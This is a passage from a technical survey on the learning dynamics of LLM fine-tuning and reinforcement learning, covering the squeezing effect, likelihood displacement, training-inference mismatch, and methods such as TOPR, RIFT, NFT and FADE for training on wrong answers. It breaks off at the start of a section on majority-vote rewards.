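Reuse removes the wrong answer much faster, which is part of its appeal. But after 100 steps the model almost never gives that answer, so the remaining 900 steps bring no benefit, and in a real network they would keep changing the shared parameters.

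### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and training repeatedly lowers the third token's probability, using a weight of −1 and a step size of 1. The first step changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20 and −0.90.

| Steps | First token | Second token | Third token (penalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
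| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |

The second token's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.04 although nothing penalises it, which is the squeezing effect again. The third token could lose at most 0.10, so most of the first token's gain comes from the second.

For small steps, an unpenalised token with probability p_j gains only if

p_j + p_a > Σ p_k²

where p_a is the penalised token's probability and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Here the sum is 0.54. The first token passes the test with 0.80, and the second fails it with 0.30. The sum is close to 1 when one token dominates, as often happens in a trained language model, so almost every other token then loses. The less probable the penalised token, the harder the test is to pass.

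*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proves these properties of the squeezing effect for a simple softmax classifier and uses them to explain why on-policy data matters. When the penalised tokens are sampled from the current model, the gains and losses from a constant penalty cancel on average. Answers from an earlier version of the model or from another source contain more tokens that are unlikely under the current model, so the gains and losses no longer cancel.

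They then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. The probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90.

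A further test supports this explanation. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began to push them down. The other answers then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model won slightly less than half of its comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude.

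*SPS* (2026) finds the same effect in reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling makes penalties on improbable tokens less frequent, but a long answer usually contains a few such tokens, and every token in a wrong answer gets the negative advantage.

### When the preferred answer loses too

DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.20 to 0.01, their ratio rises from 2 to 20. The loss falls even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

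They reproduced it in about the simplest possible setting, one prompt with single-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
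| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |

The first case is harmless because the model still agrees. In the second case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes".

Squeezing moves probability towards the most likely token, which in the first row was the preferred token, so squeezing alone does not explain these results. Razin and colleagues trace the preferred token's loss of probability to the model's internal vectors. If the preferred and rejected answers have similar vectors, pushing the rejected answer down also pushes the preferred one down, which cancels most of the upward push. The remaining push follows the difference between the two vectors, which can point towards a third token with the opposite meaning.

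In one experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar vectors prevented this drop more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term for the preferred answers.

Displacement can occur even when the loss has a lower bound, as it does in DPO. DPO's loss cannot fall below zero, but no finite set of logits reaches zero, because widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss further. DPO's updates do weaken as this gap grows, which makes them gentler than those of naive REINFORCE.

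### Collapse in practice

Llama 3 8B followed this pattern in an experiment by Le Roux and colleagues, collapsing into invalid text as training moved it away from the starting model. The starting model had generated 16 answers to each of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers trained on them in a single pass, with returns of +1 and −1 and no baseline or KL penalty.

Two details suggest that the negative weights caused the collapse. Training was stable when the team removed the wrong answers from the same data. The collapse also happened even though the training program limited the size of every gradient, which makes each step smaller but doesn't prevent a long series of steps in the same direction.

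Only about a third of the answers were wrong, so the total weight was positive. Training may have collapsed anyway because the total was negative at some positions. After a mistake in the working, every answer that continues from that point is probably wrong, so the weights there add up to a negative number. This raises the logits of tokens that none of these answers used.

Wa, Wang and colleagues tested signed weights in drug design (*Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization*, 2026). Three generators proposed molecules, a program scored how closely each one's shape matched a known drug's, and fine-tuning on the scored molecules improved the generators. New candidates came from a genetic search, which recombines or partly rewrites good molecules. The "elite" in the title are the best molecules found so far.

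The team compared equal weights, positive weights that grow with the score, and signed weights that are negative for below-average molecules. They also extended the boundedness argument to losses that are not exact log-probabilities. If a loss can grow without limit, multiplying it by a negative weight leaves it with no lower bound. As expected, the loss with signed weights fell below zero during training and kept falling, while the other two did not.

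The effect on the molecules was less uniform. Each figure is the average change in similarity score relative to the generator's usual optimiser, over three runs per task:

| Generator | Molecules weighted | Genetic search, no training | Positive weights | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InVirtuoGen | Elite | +0.032 | +0.049 | +0.003 |
| SAFE-GPT | Latest batch | +0.086 | +0.088 | +0.088 |
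| GenMol | Latest batch | 0.000 | +0.010 | +0.012 |

With InVirtuoGen, training with signed weights was worse than not training. Equal weights on the elite did best, at +0.076. The other two generators did about equally well with positive and signed weights, but this is weak evidence because training added at most 0.012 to what the search achieved alone. Unlike in those two, the signed weights in InVirtuoGen applied to the elite, so they lowered the probability of molecules that were among the best yet found. The loss has no lower bound when some weights are negative, but how much damage this does depends on which examples get the negative weights and how long training continues.

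### Why training is seldom exactly on-policy

Fresh samples avoid the runaway only if they come from the current version of the model being trained. Reusing batches and generating answers alongside training both break this condition. Coding tasks can take anywhere from minutes to days, so the model may be updated partway through an answer. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that different parts of a single answer may then come from different versions of the model.

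The generating and training programs can also give different results when their parameters are identical. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. The two programs often add the same numbers in different orders or at different precisions. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *FP8-RL* (2026) both trace the mismatch to such differences.

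*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two sources of this mismatch. The gap caused by outdated parameters grows with each update, while the numerical gap stays about the same throughout training. Sampling more often therefore shrinks only the gap caused by outdated parameters. Developers can reduce the numerical gap by using a more precise number format or by forcing the training and inference programs to calculate in the same order, which slows generation.

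The numerical gap can be large for individual tokens, even though it looks harmless on average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1 between the programs, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one case, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

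To measure the mismatch's effect on training, the same team built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with REINFORCE. With a standard generator, the training reward reached 0.574 but fell to 0.255 after step 280, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, the reward reached 0.753, and the AIME 2024 score reached 0.534. The runs differed only in the mismatch, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse, at least in mathematics.

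GRPO's clipping did not prevent the problem in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact but fell with the standard generator, to about 0.4 when the importance ratio used that generator's old probabilities and close to zero when the training program recalculated them. When they were recalculated, the mismatch distorted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones.

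### Positive weights can run away too

Marek and Ryabinin found that positive weights can make training less stable under some mismatches. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown puzzles and slightly altered the parameters of the copy that wrote the answers. When that copy stayed fixed, only returns of 1 and 0, with no baseline, gave stable training. When they refreshed the copy from the trained model after every step, those returns were the least stable, and subtracting the group mean was the most stable.

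Their explanation splits the average update at one position into two parts:

E[R · ∇log p] = E[R] · E[∇log p] + Cov(R, ∇log p)

Here p is the trained model's probability of the sampled token, and the averages are over answers from the generating copy. The covariance contains the information about which tokens lead to better answers. Marek and Ryabinin call the other part drift. When the gradient is taken with respect to the logits, E[∇log p] equals the copy's probabilities minus the trained model's. Drift is therefore fine-tuning with the copy as the teacher when the average return is positive.

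Suppose the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.50 and a small error makes its copy give 0.51. If the copy is fixed, the trained model's probability drifts up to 0.51 and stops. But if each update also refreshes the copy, the copy's probability is again slightly higher, and the token's probability keeps rising even if the token has no effect on the reward. The loss at each step has a lower bound, but the target moves with the model. This is why fine-tuning on a completely different model's answers can be stable while a rounding error destabilises reinforcement learning.

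Subtracting the group mean reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages average to zero over all answers, but not over the answers that share a particular opening. After an opening that usually leads to a correct answer, the average advantage is positive, so drift pulls the model towards the copy. After an opening that contains a mistake, the average is negative, so drift pushes the model away from the copy.

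Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centring, subtracts the average gradient E[∇log p] at each position, which cancels the drift without an importance ratio. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base by storing the generating copy's numbers at lower and lower precision:

- **8-bit copy:** Uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 per cent accuracy on the training problems.
- **4-bit storage of the copy's working memory:** Uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. Score centring reached 52 per cent and capped importance ratios 51.
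- **Harshest setting:** Score centring reached 30 per cent, capped ratios 12, and every other method less than 5.

These settings were deliberately severe and the answers short, so score centring may help by a different amount in ordinary training. They also suggest why published results vary. When the mismatch is mild, drift takes more steps to build up, so a short run may end before drift does visible harm.

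### What a floor does not prevent

Reaching the minimum on a fixed batch can itself be a problem. A model that reached it for the batch of four would have memorised those four answers, giving the weakest wrong one a probability of 0.07 and every answer outside the batch a probability of zero. Training normally stops long before this point, but repeated passes over a small set move the model towards it.

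A lower bound on the loss doesn't preserve a variety of solutions either. The loss is lowest when the model matches the target, so if the target contains only one way of solving a problem, the other ways disappear. Zhu and colleagues' experiment showed this loss of variety as a fall in pass@256.

Positive weights can also strengthen the wrong associations. Ren and Sutherland tracked how likely a model was to answer one training question with the answer to another. During fine-tuning this probability kept rising, although no training example paired the two. They suggest this may be one reason fine-tuned models sometimes give facts from unrelated answers.

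Stable training can achieve very little. Wa and colleagues fine-tuned InVirtuoGen on the best of its own molecules, with equal positive weights and no genetic search. Over four tasks, its top molecules had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the untrained generator and 0.69 when the search supplied better molecules to learn from.

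## Learning from wrong answers without losing stability

Fine-tuning only on correct answers is stable, but it wastes the computation used to generate the wrong ones. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of 4,000 mathematics problems, and 21,419 of the 32,000 answers were wrong. The waste is worst on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of 16 answers will be correct, in which case filtering leaves nothing to train on for that problem.

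Filtering out wrong answers also ties the model to the distribution that generated the data. Suppose the old model starts half of its answers with a careful method that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and half with a shortcut that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Its solve rate is 40 per cent. Three quarters of its correct answers use the careful method, so a model fitted to them still takes the shortcut a quarter of the time. If nothing else improves, it solves 50 per cent of the problems, and further progress requires new answers. A signed update also uses the wrong answers. With returns of +1 and −1, the shortcut's average return is −0.6, so the update keeps moving the model away from it.

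### Penalties that fade

Naive REINFORCE collapses on reused answers because its penalty on a wrong answer stays the same size however improbable the answer becomes. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, shrinks the penalty instead. A model μ writes the answers, the program stores each answer's probability μ(y), and a checker gives returns of +1 or −1. Training then uses these weights:

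correct answer: +1

wrong answer: −min( π(y)/μ(y), 1 )

Correct answers get an ordinary supervised update. Each wrong answer gets a negative weight whose size is the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y), truncated at 1. If μ gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.05, its weight is −0.1. A wrong answer y appears in the data with frequency μ(y), so when the ratio is below 1, its average penalty is μ(y) × π(y)/μ(y) = π(y). It would get the same average penalty if the current model were generating the answers, which is why the runaway stops.

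Le Roux and colleagues do not apply the ratio to correct answers, so that the model can quickly relearn a good answer that has become improbable. With the ratio, the update would be weakest for those improbable answers.

The objective behind TOPR has a finite upper bound, and the proof is short. Write x = π(y)/μ(y). The TOPR update is the gradient of the average, over answers from μ, of the return times a function ρ(x):

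correct answers: ρ(x) = 1 + log x

wrong answers: ρ(x) = x if x ≤ 1, and 1 + log x if x > 1

For a wrong answer, ρ is never negative and the return is −1, so the answer adds at most zero. For a correct answer, log x ≤ x − 1 gives ρ(x) ≤ x. The correct answers together therefore add at most

Σ μ(y) · π(y)/μ(y) = Σ π(y) ≤ 1

where the sums run over correct answers. The objective can never exceed 1. The bound depends on letting the penalty fade all the way to zero. If the weight could not fall below some small constant a, the function for improbable wrong answers would become a(1 + log(x/a)), which goes to minus infinity as x shrinks. Multiplied by a return of −1, it would grow without limit, even for a = 0.01.

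The ratio covers the whole answer, so the fade can be abrupt. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 per cent less probable, the ratio falls to 0.0066 and the answer has almost no further effect.

Reward Informed Fine-Tuning (RIFT), from Liu and colleagues, also shrinks the penalty as a wrong answer becomes less likely, but it doesn't need stored probabilities. It keeps log π(y) in the loss for correct answers and replaces it with π(y) for wrong ones. A wrong answer with return −0.2 then adds 0.2π(y) to the loss, and this term lies between 0 and 0.2. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the answer's weight in the general formula is −0.2π(y). DFT makes the same change to demonstrations, while RIFT makes it only for wrong answers.

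Liu and colleagues blame the collapse of the naive loss on a derivative that grows like 1/π(y), but that factor cancels when the derivative is taken with respect to the logits, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. RIFT helps because its penalty fades as π(y) shrinks. This can only work if π is the probability of a token or some average over tokens, because the probability of a complete 500-token answer is so small that the penalty would be practically zero.

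### A supervised loss for wrong answers

Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) reaches a similar result by treating failures as data to be modelled. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that the old model is a mixture of its correct and its wrong answers:

μ(y) = p μ⁺(y) + (1 − p) μ⁻(y)

Here p is the solve rate, μ⁺ is the old model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, and μ⁻ is the same with the correct answers removed. The aim is to make π match μ⁺, which is also the filter's target. Rearranging the mixture shows that any choice of π implies a distribution over wrong answers:

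π⁻(y) = ( μ(y) − p π(y) ) / (1 − p)

The algorithm raises log π(y) for correct answers and log π⁻(y) for wrong ones. Since μ and p are fixed, π⁻(y) can rise only if π(y) falls. Suppose a prompt has a solve rate of 0.25 and only one possible wrong answer, which the old model gives with probability 0.75. For that answer, π⁻(y) starts at (0.75 − 0.25 × 0.75)/0.75 = 0.75. When π(y) falls to zero, π⁻(y) reaches 1 and the loss −log π⁻(y) reaches zero. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the wrong answers alone would also end at μ⁺.

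Differentiating the loss gives a correct answer weight 1 and a wrong answer weight −px/(1 − px), where x is again π(y)/μ(y). At the start x = 1, so for p = 0.25 the weights are +1 and −0.33. NFT also gives each prompt a weight that favours hard ones. If that weight is √((1 − p)/p), here 1.73, the answer weights become +1.73 and −0.58. These equal GRPO's advantages for the batch of four when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues prove that the two methods have identical gradients when the data are exactly on-policy. Once the model has moved away from μ, GRPO sets a gradient to zero at the clipping limit, whereas NFT lets it decay.

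NFT applies the formula to each token. This is an approximation, because the formula uses one solve rate for the whole answer, while the chance of success changes over the course of an answer. The logarithm also fails if the probability of a token in a wrong answer rises so far that px exceeds 1, so NFT puts a lower limit on the ratio inside the logarithm. A limit near zero allows very large penalties on tokens in wrong answers whose probability is rising, and that made the results worse.

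### Lowering the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE, from Arnal and colleagues, leaves the form of the update alone and changes only the baseline. It subtracts the group mean minus a constant δ, so an answer with return R gets the weight

R − (mean − δ) = (R − mean) + δ

In the batch of four with δ = 0.1, the correct answer's weight rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and each wrong answer's weight rises from −0.25 to −0.15. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the right-hand side as the sum of an ordinary REINFORCE update and an update that imitates everything the older model wrote. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way and adds that the imitation keeps the model within what the data cover.

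The method gains stability by adding some of the pull towards the old model that makes filtering slow. In relative terms, this pull is strongest where the old model is worst. If all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO gives them weight zero, but this method gives each one +δ, so the update trains the model to imitate wrong answers.

An outside test of the method gave mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO in off-policy training. The method averaged 48.4 per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them, including grade-school problems (85.8 against 80.4), and lower on all three sets drawn from the American AMC and AIME competitions.

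The table shows how each method treats a wrong answer as training makes it less probable. It assumes a solve rate of 0.25, δ = 0.1, and, for RIFT, a token that started with probability 0.5.

| Method | Probability unchanged | Down to a half | Down to a tenth | Down to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive REINFORCE | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
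| GRPO with clipping | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPR | −1 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| NFT | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| RIFT | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

GRPO's clipping also stops the penalty on wrong answers, but it stops learning from correct answers just as early. When Le Roux and colleagues tried PPO, which has the same clipping rule, on a fixed set of answers, it made little progress because the probability ratios for most answers soon left the permitted interval.

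### How much the failures add

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on the grade-school problems where naive REINFORCE had collapsed, using the same answers from Llama 3 8B. TOPR improved throughout the run and finished well ahead of DPO. Deleting the wrong answers substantially lowered the final accuracy. Most of the difference came from problems that the model rarely or never solved.

Some of this gain came from better formatting. The checker counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required phrase introducing the result, and of the four methods compared, only TOPR made such answers much rarer. Formatting also improved when the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge other models' solutions. Its accuracy rose from 32.6 to 70.9 per cent, while the share of verdicts that the program couldn't read fell from 34.2 to 0.9 per cent. A penalty is well suited to removing an unwanted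 behaviour when the model can already produce the alternative. It is harder to tell from these tests how much the models learned about mathematics from wrong answers.

NFT and RIFT offer cleaner comparisons, since both teams also ran a version that used only the correct answers. Each row shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six benchmarks for NFT and seven for RIFT:

| Model and data | Method | Before training | Correct answers only | All answers |
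|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, new answers each round | NFT | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, new answers each round | NFT | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fixed answers (MATH) | RIFT | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fixed answers (NuminaMath) | RIFT | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixed answers (MATH) | RIFT | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixed answers (NuminaMath) | RIFT | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 |

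Training on wrong answers helped every time, but correct answers produced most of the gain. Chen, Zheng and colleagues estimate that correct answers accounted for about 80 per cent of the total gain for the 32-billion-parameter model. NFT's results were close to those of DAPO, the GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit, which scored 51.2 and 59.9 on the two models. The similarity supports the team's view that reinforcement learning's lead over filtering comes largely from using wrong answers.

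The largest gap in the table, 11.4 points, is also the least trustworthy. Filtering barely improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one dataset but improved it by 13 points on the other, which looks more like a bad training run than a general benefit of learning from failures. Liu and colleagues also trained the filtered version at five times RIFT's learning rate, and high learning rates can hurt fine-tuning badly. If training on failures helped most where correct answers are scarce, RIFT should have gained most on NuminaMath, where only about a third of the answers were correct. The larger model did gain most there, by half a point, but the smaller one did not.

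### The best share of correct answers

A baseline changes the balance between correct and wrong answers, and Le Roux and colleagues measured what balance works best for TOPR. With returns of +1 and −1 and a baseline c, a correct answer has weight 1 − c and a wrong one −(1 + c). If a share p of the answers is correct, the effective share of correct answers is

p(1 − c) / [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) ]

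When half the answers in a dataset are correct, c = 0.7 gives weights of 0.3 and −1.7 and an effective share of 15 per cent. The team built two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10 per cent correct and one with 50 per cent, and varied c until the effective share ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. In both sets, accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10 to 20 per cent and dropped markedly above 50 per cent. The actual share of correct answers affected accuracy much less.

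This balance is much less even than GRPO's, where the two sides are equal, but the formula leaves out how the weight on wrong answers shrinks as they become less probable. Once the wrong answers have fallen to a tenth of their original probability, an initial balance of 15 to 85 between correct and wrong answers has become 15 to 8.5, and the correct answers carry more weight.

At the same effective share, choosing the answers worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. The team turned this into a sampling rule named after *Anna Karenina*, which opens with the remark that happy families are alike and unhappy ones differ. The model writes 64 answers per problem, and training keeps the first correct one and fills the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. After several rounds on grade-school mathematics, this reached 79.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for uniform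 sampling. On the harder MATH problems it helped less in the early rounds, when correct answers were scarce and discarding any of them was harmful.

However, the rule both raises the share of failures and stops easy problems from contributing dozens of correct answers each. The second change alone gives hard problems more influence, so not all of the 4.2-point gain is evidence that learning from failures helps.

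In further tests, applying TOPR's truncated ratio to correct answers as well gave slightly higher peak accuracy, but this version failed to recover when correct answers were few. Removing the truncation did no harm under the default settings, though the gradients grew steadily. With 60 per cent wrong answers in the data and a looser limit on gradient size, the untruncated version damaged the model, raising the share of malformed answers from 12 per cent before training to 31 per cent. TOPR still improved on the starting model under these conditions.

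### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues went further and removed the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems with eight answers to each, using only the correct answers, only the wrong ones, or both. Training on correct answers alone had reduced the model's variety. Training on wrong answers alone did not:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
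|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct at +0.1, wrong at −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained without reinforcing correct answers came within a point of GRPO on pass@1. The MATH result is stronger evidence than the AIME results for pass@256, which are weak evidence because the exam has 30 problems and each one is worth 3.3 points.

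The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write a long chain of thought before answering, but the team trained it with that mode switched off. Penalizing only its wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it scores with the mode on, while rewarding only its correct answers brought no improvement. Penalties were enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

Whether a penalty concentrates probability, as in the squeezing effect, or spreads it out depends on which token is penalised. In the first example of that effect, the token probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and penalising the second token raised the first to 0.81. Penalising the first token instead gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, a more even distribution than before. A model that samples its own answers usually draws its likely tokens, so on-policy penalties often spread probability out, whereas penalties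 on stale answers more often concentrate it.

With returns of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training only on correct answers uses a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong ones uses a baseline of 1. This is the only difference between them, and it doesn't change the average update on exactly on-policy data, so the difference in the table must have another source. With eight samples, training on correct answers makes the ones drawn more likely at the expense of every other answer, including correct ones that weren't drawn. Training on wrong answers makes the ones drawn less likely and the other answers more likely. The team also takes more than one step on each batch, so the data are not exactly on-policy.

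Decugis and colleagues add an explanation based on the optimiser. Tokens that appear in no sampled answer still get a small push, whose direction depends on the sum of the batch's weights. In plain gradient descent this push is negligible for rare tokens. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so rare tokens get steps about as large as other tokens do. Too much weight on successes therefore lowers the probability of every token the model hasn't sampled, and too much weight on failures raises it, even for tokens that make no sense.

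That fits a limitation reported by Zhu and colleagues, who found that training on failures alone made the model worse after hundreds of steps. Keeping the correct answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline.

*ResRL* (2026) argues that extra weight on failures improves pass@k but may do little for pass@1, and attributes this to the steps that wrong and correct answers share. A wrong solution may set up the equation correctly and make an error only in the last line, but the penalty applies to every token. *ResRL* compares the model's internal vectors for wrong and correct answers and directs the penalty at the part of a wrong answer's vectors that the correct answers cannot account for.

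### Adjusting sign and difficulty during training

Many methods that change the balance of signs also change which prompts count most, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Decugis and colleagues varied the two separately, starting from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They changed the sign balance by dividing every negative advantage by a constant δ (unrelated to the δ above), so that δ = 0.5 doubles the penalties on every prompt. To change the preference for hard prompts, they multiplied both positive and negative advantages by (1 − p)^(α − 1).

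Their method FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) adjusts both settings as training proceeds:

α = (1 − average solve rate) / average solve rate

δ = 1 + entropy − target entropy, kept between 0.3 and 1

When the average solve rate is 0.25, α is 3, and prompts with a solve rate of 0.25 get the most weight. When the average is 0.5, α is 1 and the extra preference for hard prompts disappears. If the entropy is 0.4 below its target, δ is 0.6 and failures count 1.67 times as much as successes. If the entropy is at or above the target, successes and failures count equally.

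The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and a 32-billion-parameter model. Both learned from programming-contest problems with right-or-wrong returns. The scores are for LiveCodeBench:

| Weights | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
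| Correct answers only | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Equal signs | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Failures doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Equal signs, harder prompts favoured (α = 2) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

Removing the failures lowered the smaller model's pass@1 by 8 points, while doubling them lowered it by less than 2, which is within the noise. FADE had the best result in every column, but a fixed preference for harder prompts accounts for nearly all of its gain in pass@1 on the smaller model. On the larger model, its lead over equal signs is about the size of the reported standard deviation.

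As expected, entropy fell when successes had extra weight and rose when failures did. But runs with higher entropy did not produce more varied solutions; if anything, their solutions were less varied. This is evidence against Zhu and colleagues' reading of high entropy as a sign of useful variety. In the smaller model, too much weight on failures made successive updates collapse onto a single direction in parameter space, so they no longer carried information about what separates good answers from bad.

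Difficulty affected variety more clearly than sign did. In software-engineering tasks with a 35-billion-parameter model, the team fitted the failure rate after k attempts to a curve proportional to k^(−b), where a larger b means that extra attempts help more. Before training, b was 0.39. Training with equal signs and no preference for hard prompts lowered b to 0.34, because it mostly made half-solved tasks easier. Setting α = 2 kept b at 0.39.

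### Why the recommendations differ

These studies recommend very different balances:

| Study | Recommended balance | Age of the answers | What limits the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | Favour correct answers | Off-policy | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | +1 for correct, −0.2 for wrong | Fixed set, three passes | Fades |
| Decugis and colleagues | Equal, with more on failures if entropy collapses | Up to 30 steps | Clipping |
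| Le Roux and colleagues | 10 to 20 per cent on correct answers | Fixed set, one pass per round | Fades |
| Zhu and colleagues | +0.1 for correct, −1 for wrong | A few steps at most | Clipping |

The last two agree more closely than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues' model started with a solve rate of 63 per cent on MATH. At that rate, weights of +0.1 and −1 give an effective share of about 15 per cent, in the middle of the range that Le Roux and colleagues found.

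Staleness can explain much of the conflict with Arnal and colleagues, who conclude that off-policy training should concentrate on correct answers while on-policy training can safely use both correct and wrong ones. Their penalty doesn't fade, so when answers are old, a low baseline is the only protection. TOPR's answers are just as old, but its penalty fades, which removes the danger and makes a high baseline useful. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that generate answers alongside training. Advantages that sum to zero are meant to balance the positive and negative terms, but each advantage multiplies a log-probability under the current model. As the model moves away from the one that wrote the answers, the terms can stop cancelling even though the advantages still sum to zero.

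RIFT's penalty also fades, so staleness cannot explain why it was set so small. By the same formula, RIFT's effective share of correct answers was 71 to 97 per cent, far above the best range for TOPR. The idea of a smaller negative return came from earlier work. RIFT's gains over filtering show that a small penalty helps, but a larger one might help more.

The failures also differ. Many of Llama 3's were badly formatted, which a model can quickly learn to avoid. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that wrong answers with plausible reasoning are more useful for training than obviously bad ones, and trains a separate model to write the plausible ones. When a penalty takes probability away from a wrong answer, a strong mathematics model such as Zhu and colleagues' has good alternatives to shift it to. The 7-billion-parameter model in the FADE study had recently learned its reasoning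 from another model's traces, and heavy penalties made it forget them.

Training length also matters. Decugis and colleagues typically evaluated their models after about 20,000 steps, while Zhu and colleagues saw failure-only training deteriorate after hundreds of steps. A balance that looks best in a short run may cause training to deteriorate in a longer one.

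## Without correctness labels: rewards from the model's own agreement or confidence

Many questions have no answer key, and writing one is expensive. Reinforcement learning can still run if a number computed from the model's own output replaces the return. The rest of the algorithm, including GRPO's signed advantages and clipping, stays the same.

### Voting in place of an answer key

The simplest substitute is a majority vote. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a return of 1 and the others get 0, and GRPO then trains on 32 of the 64. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their correct answers. The vote is repeated each time a question recurs, so the label can change during training.

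Suppose four answers end in 12, 12, 12 and 7. The returns are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are +0.58 for each 12 and −1.73 for the 7. A checker that marked 12 correct would produce the same update.

Accuracy, in per cent, rose on nearly every benchmark (GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions):

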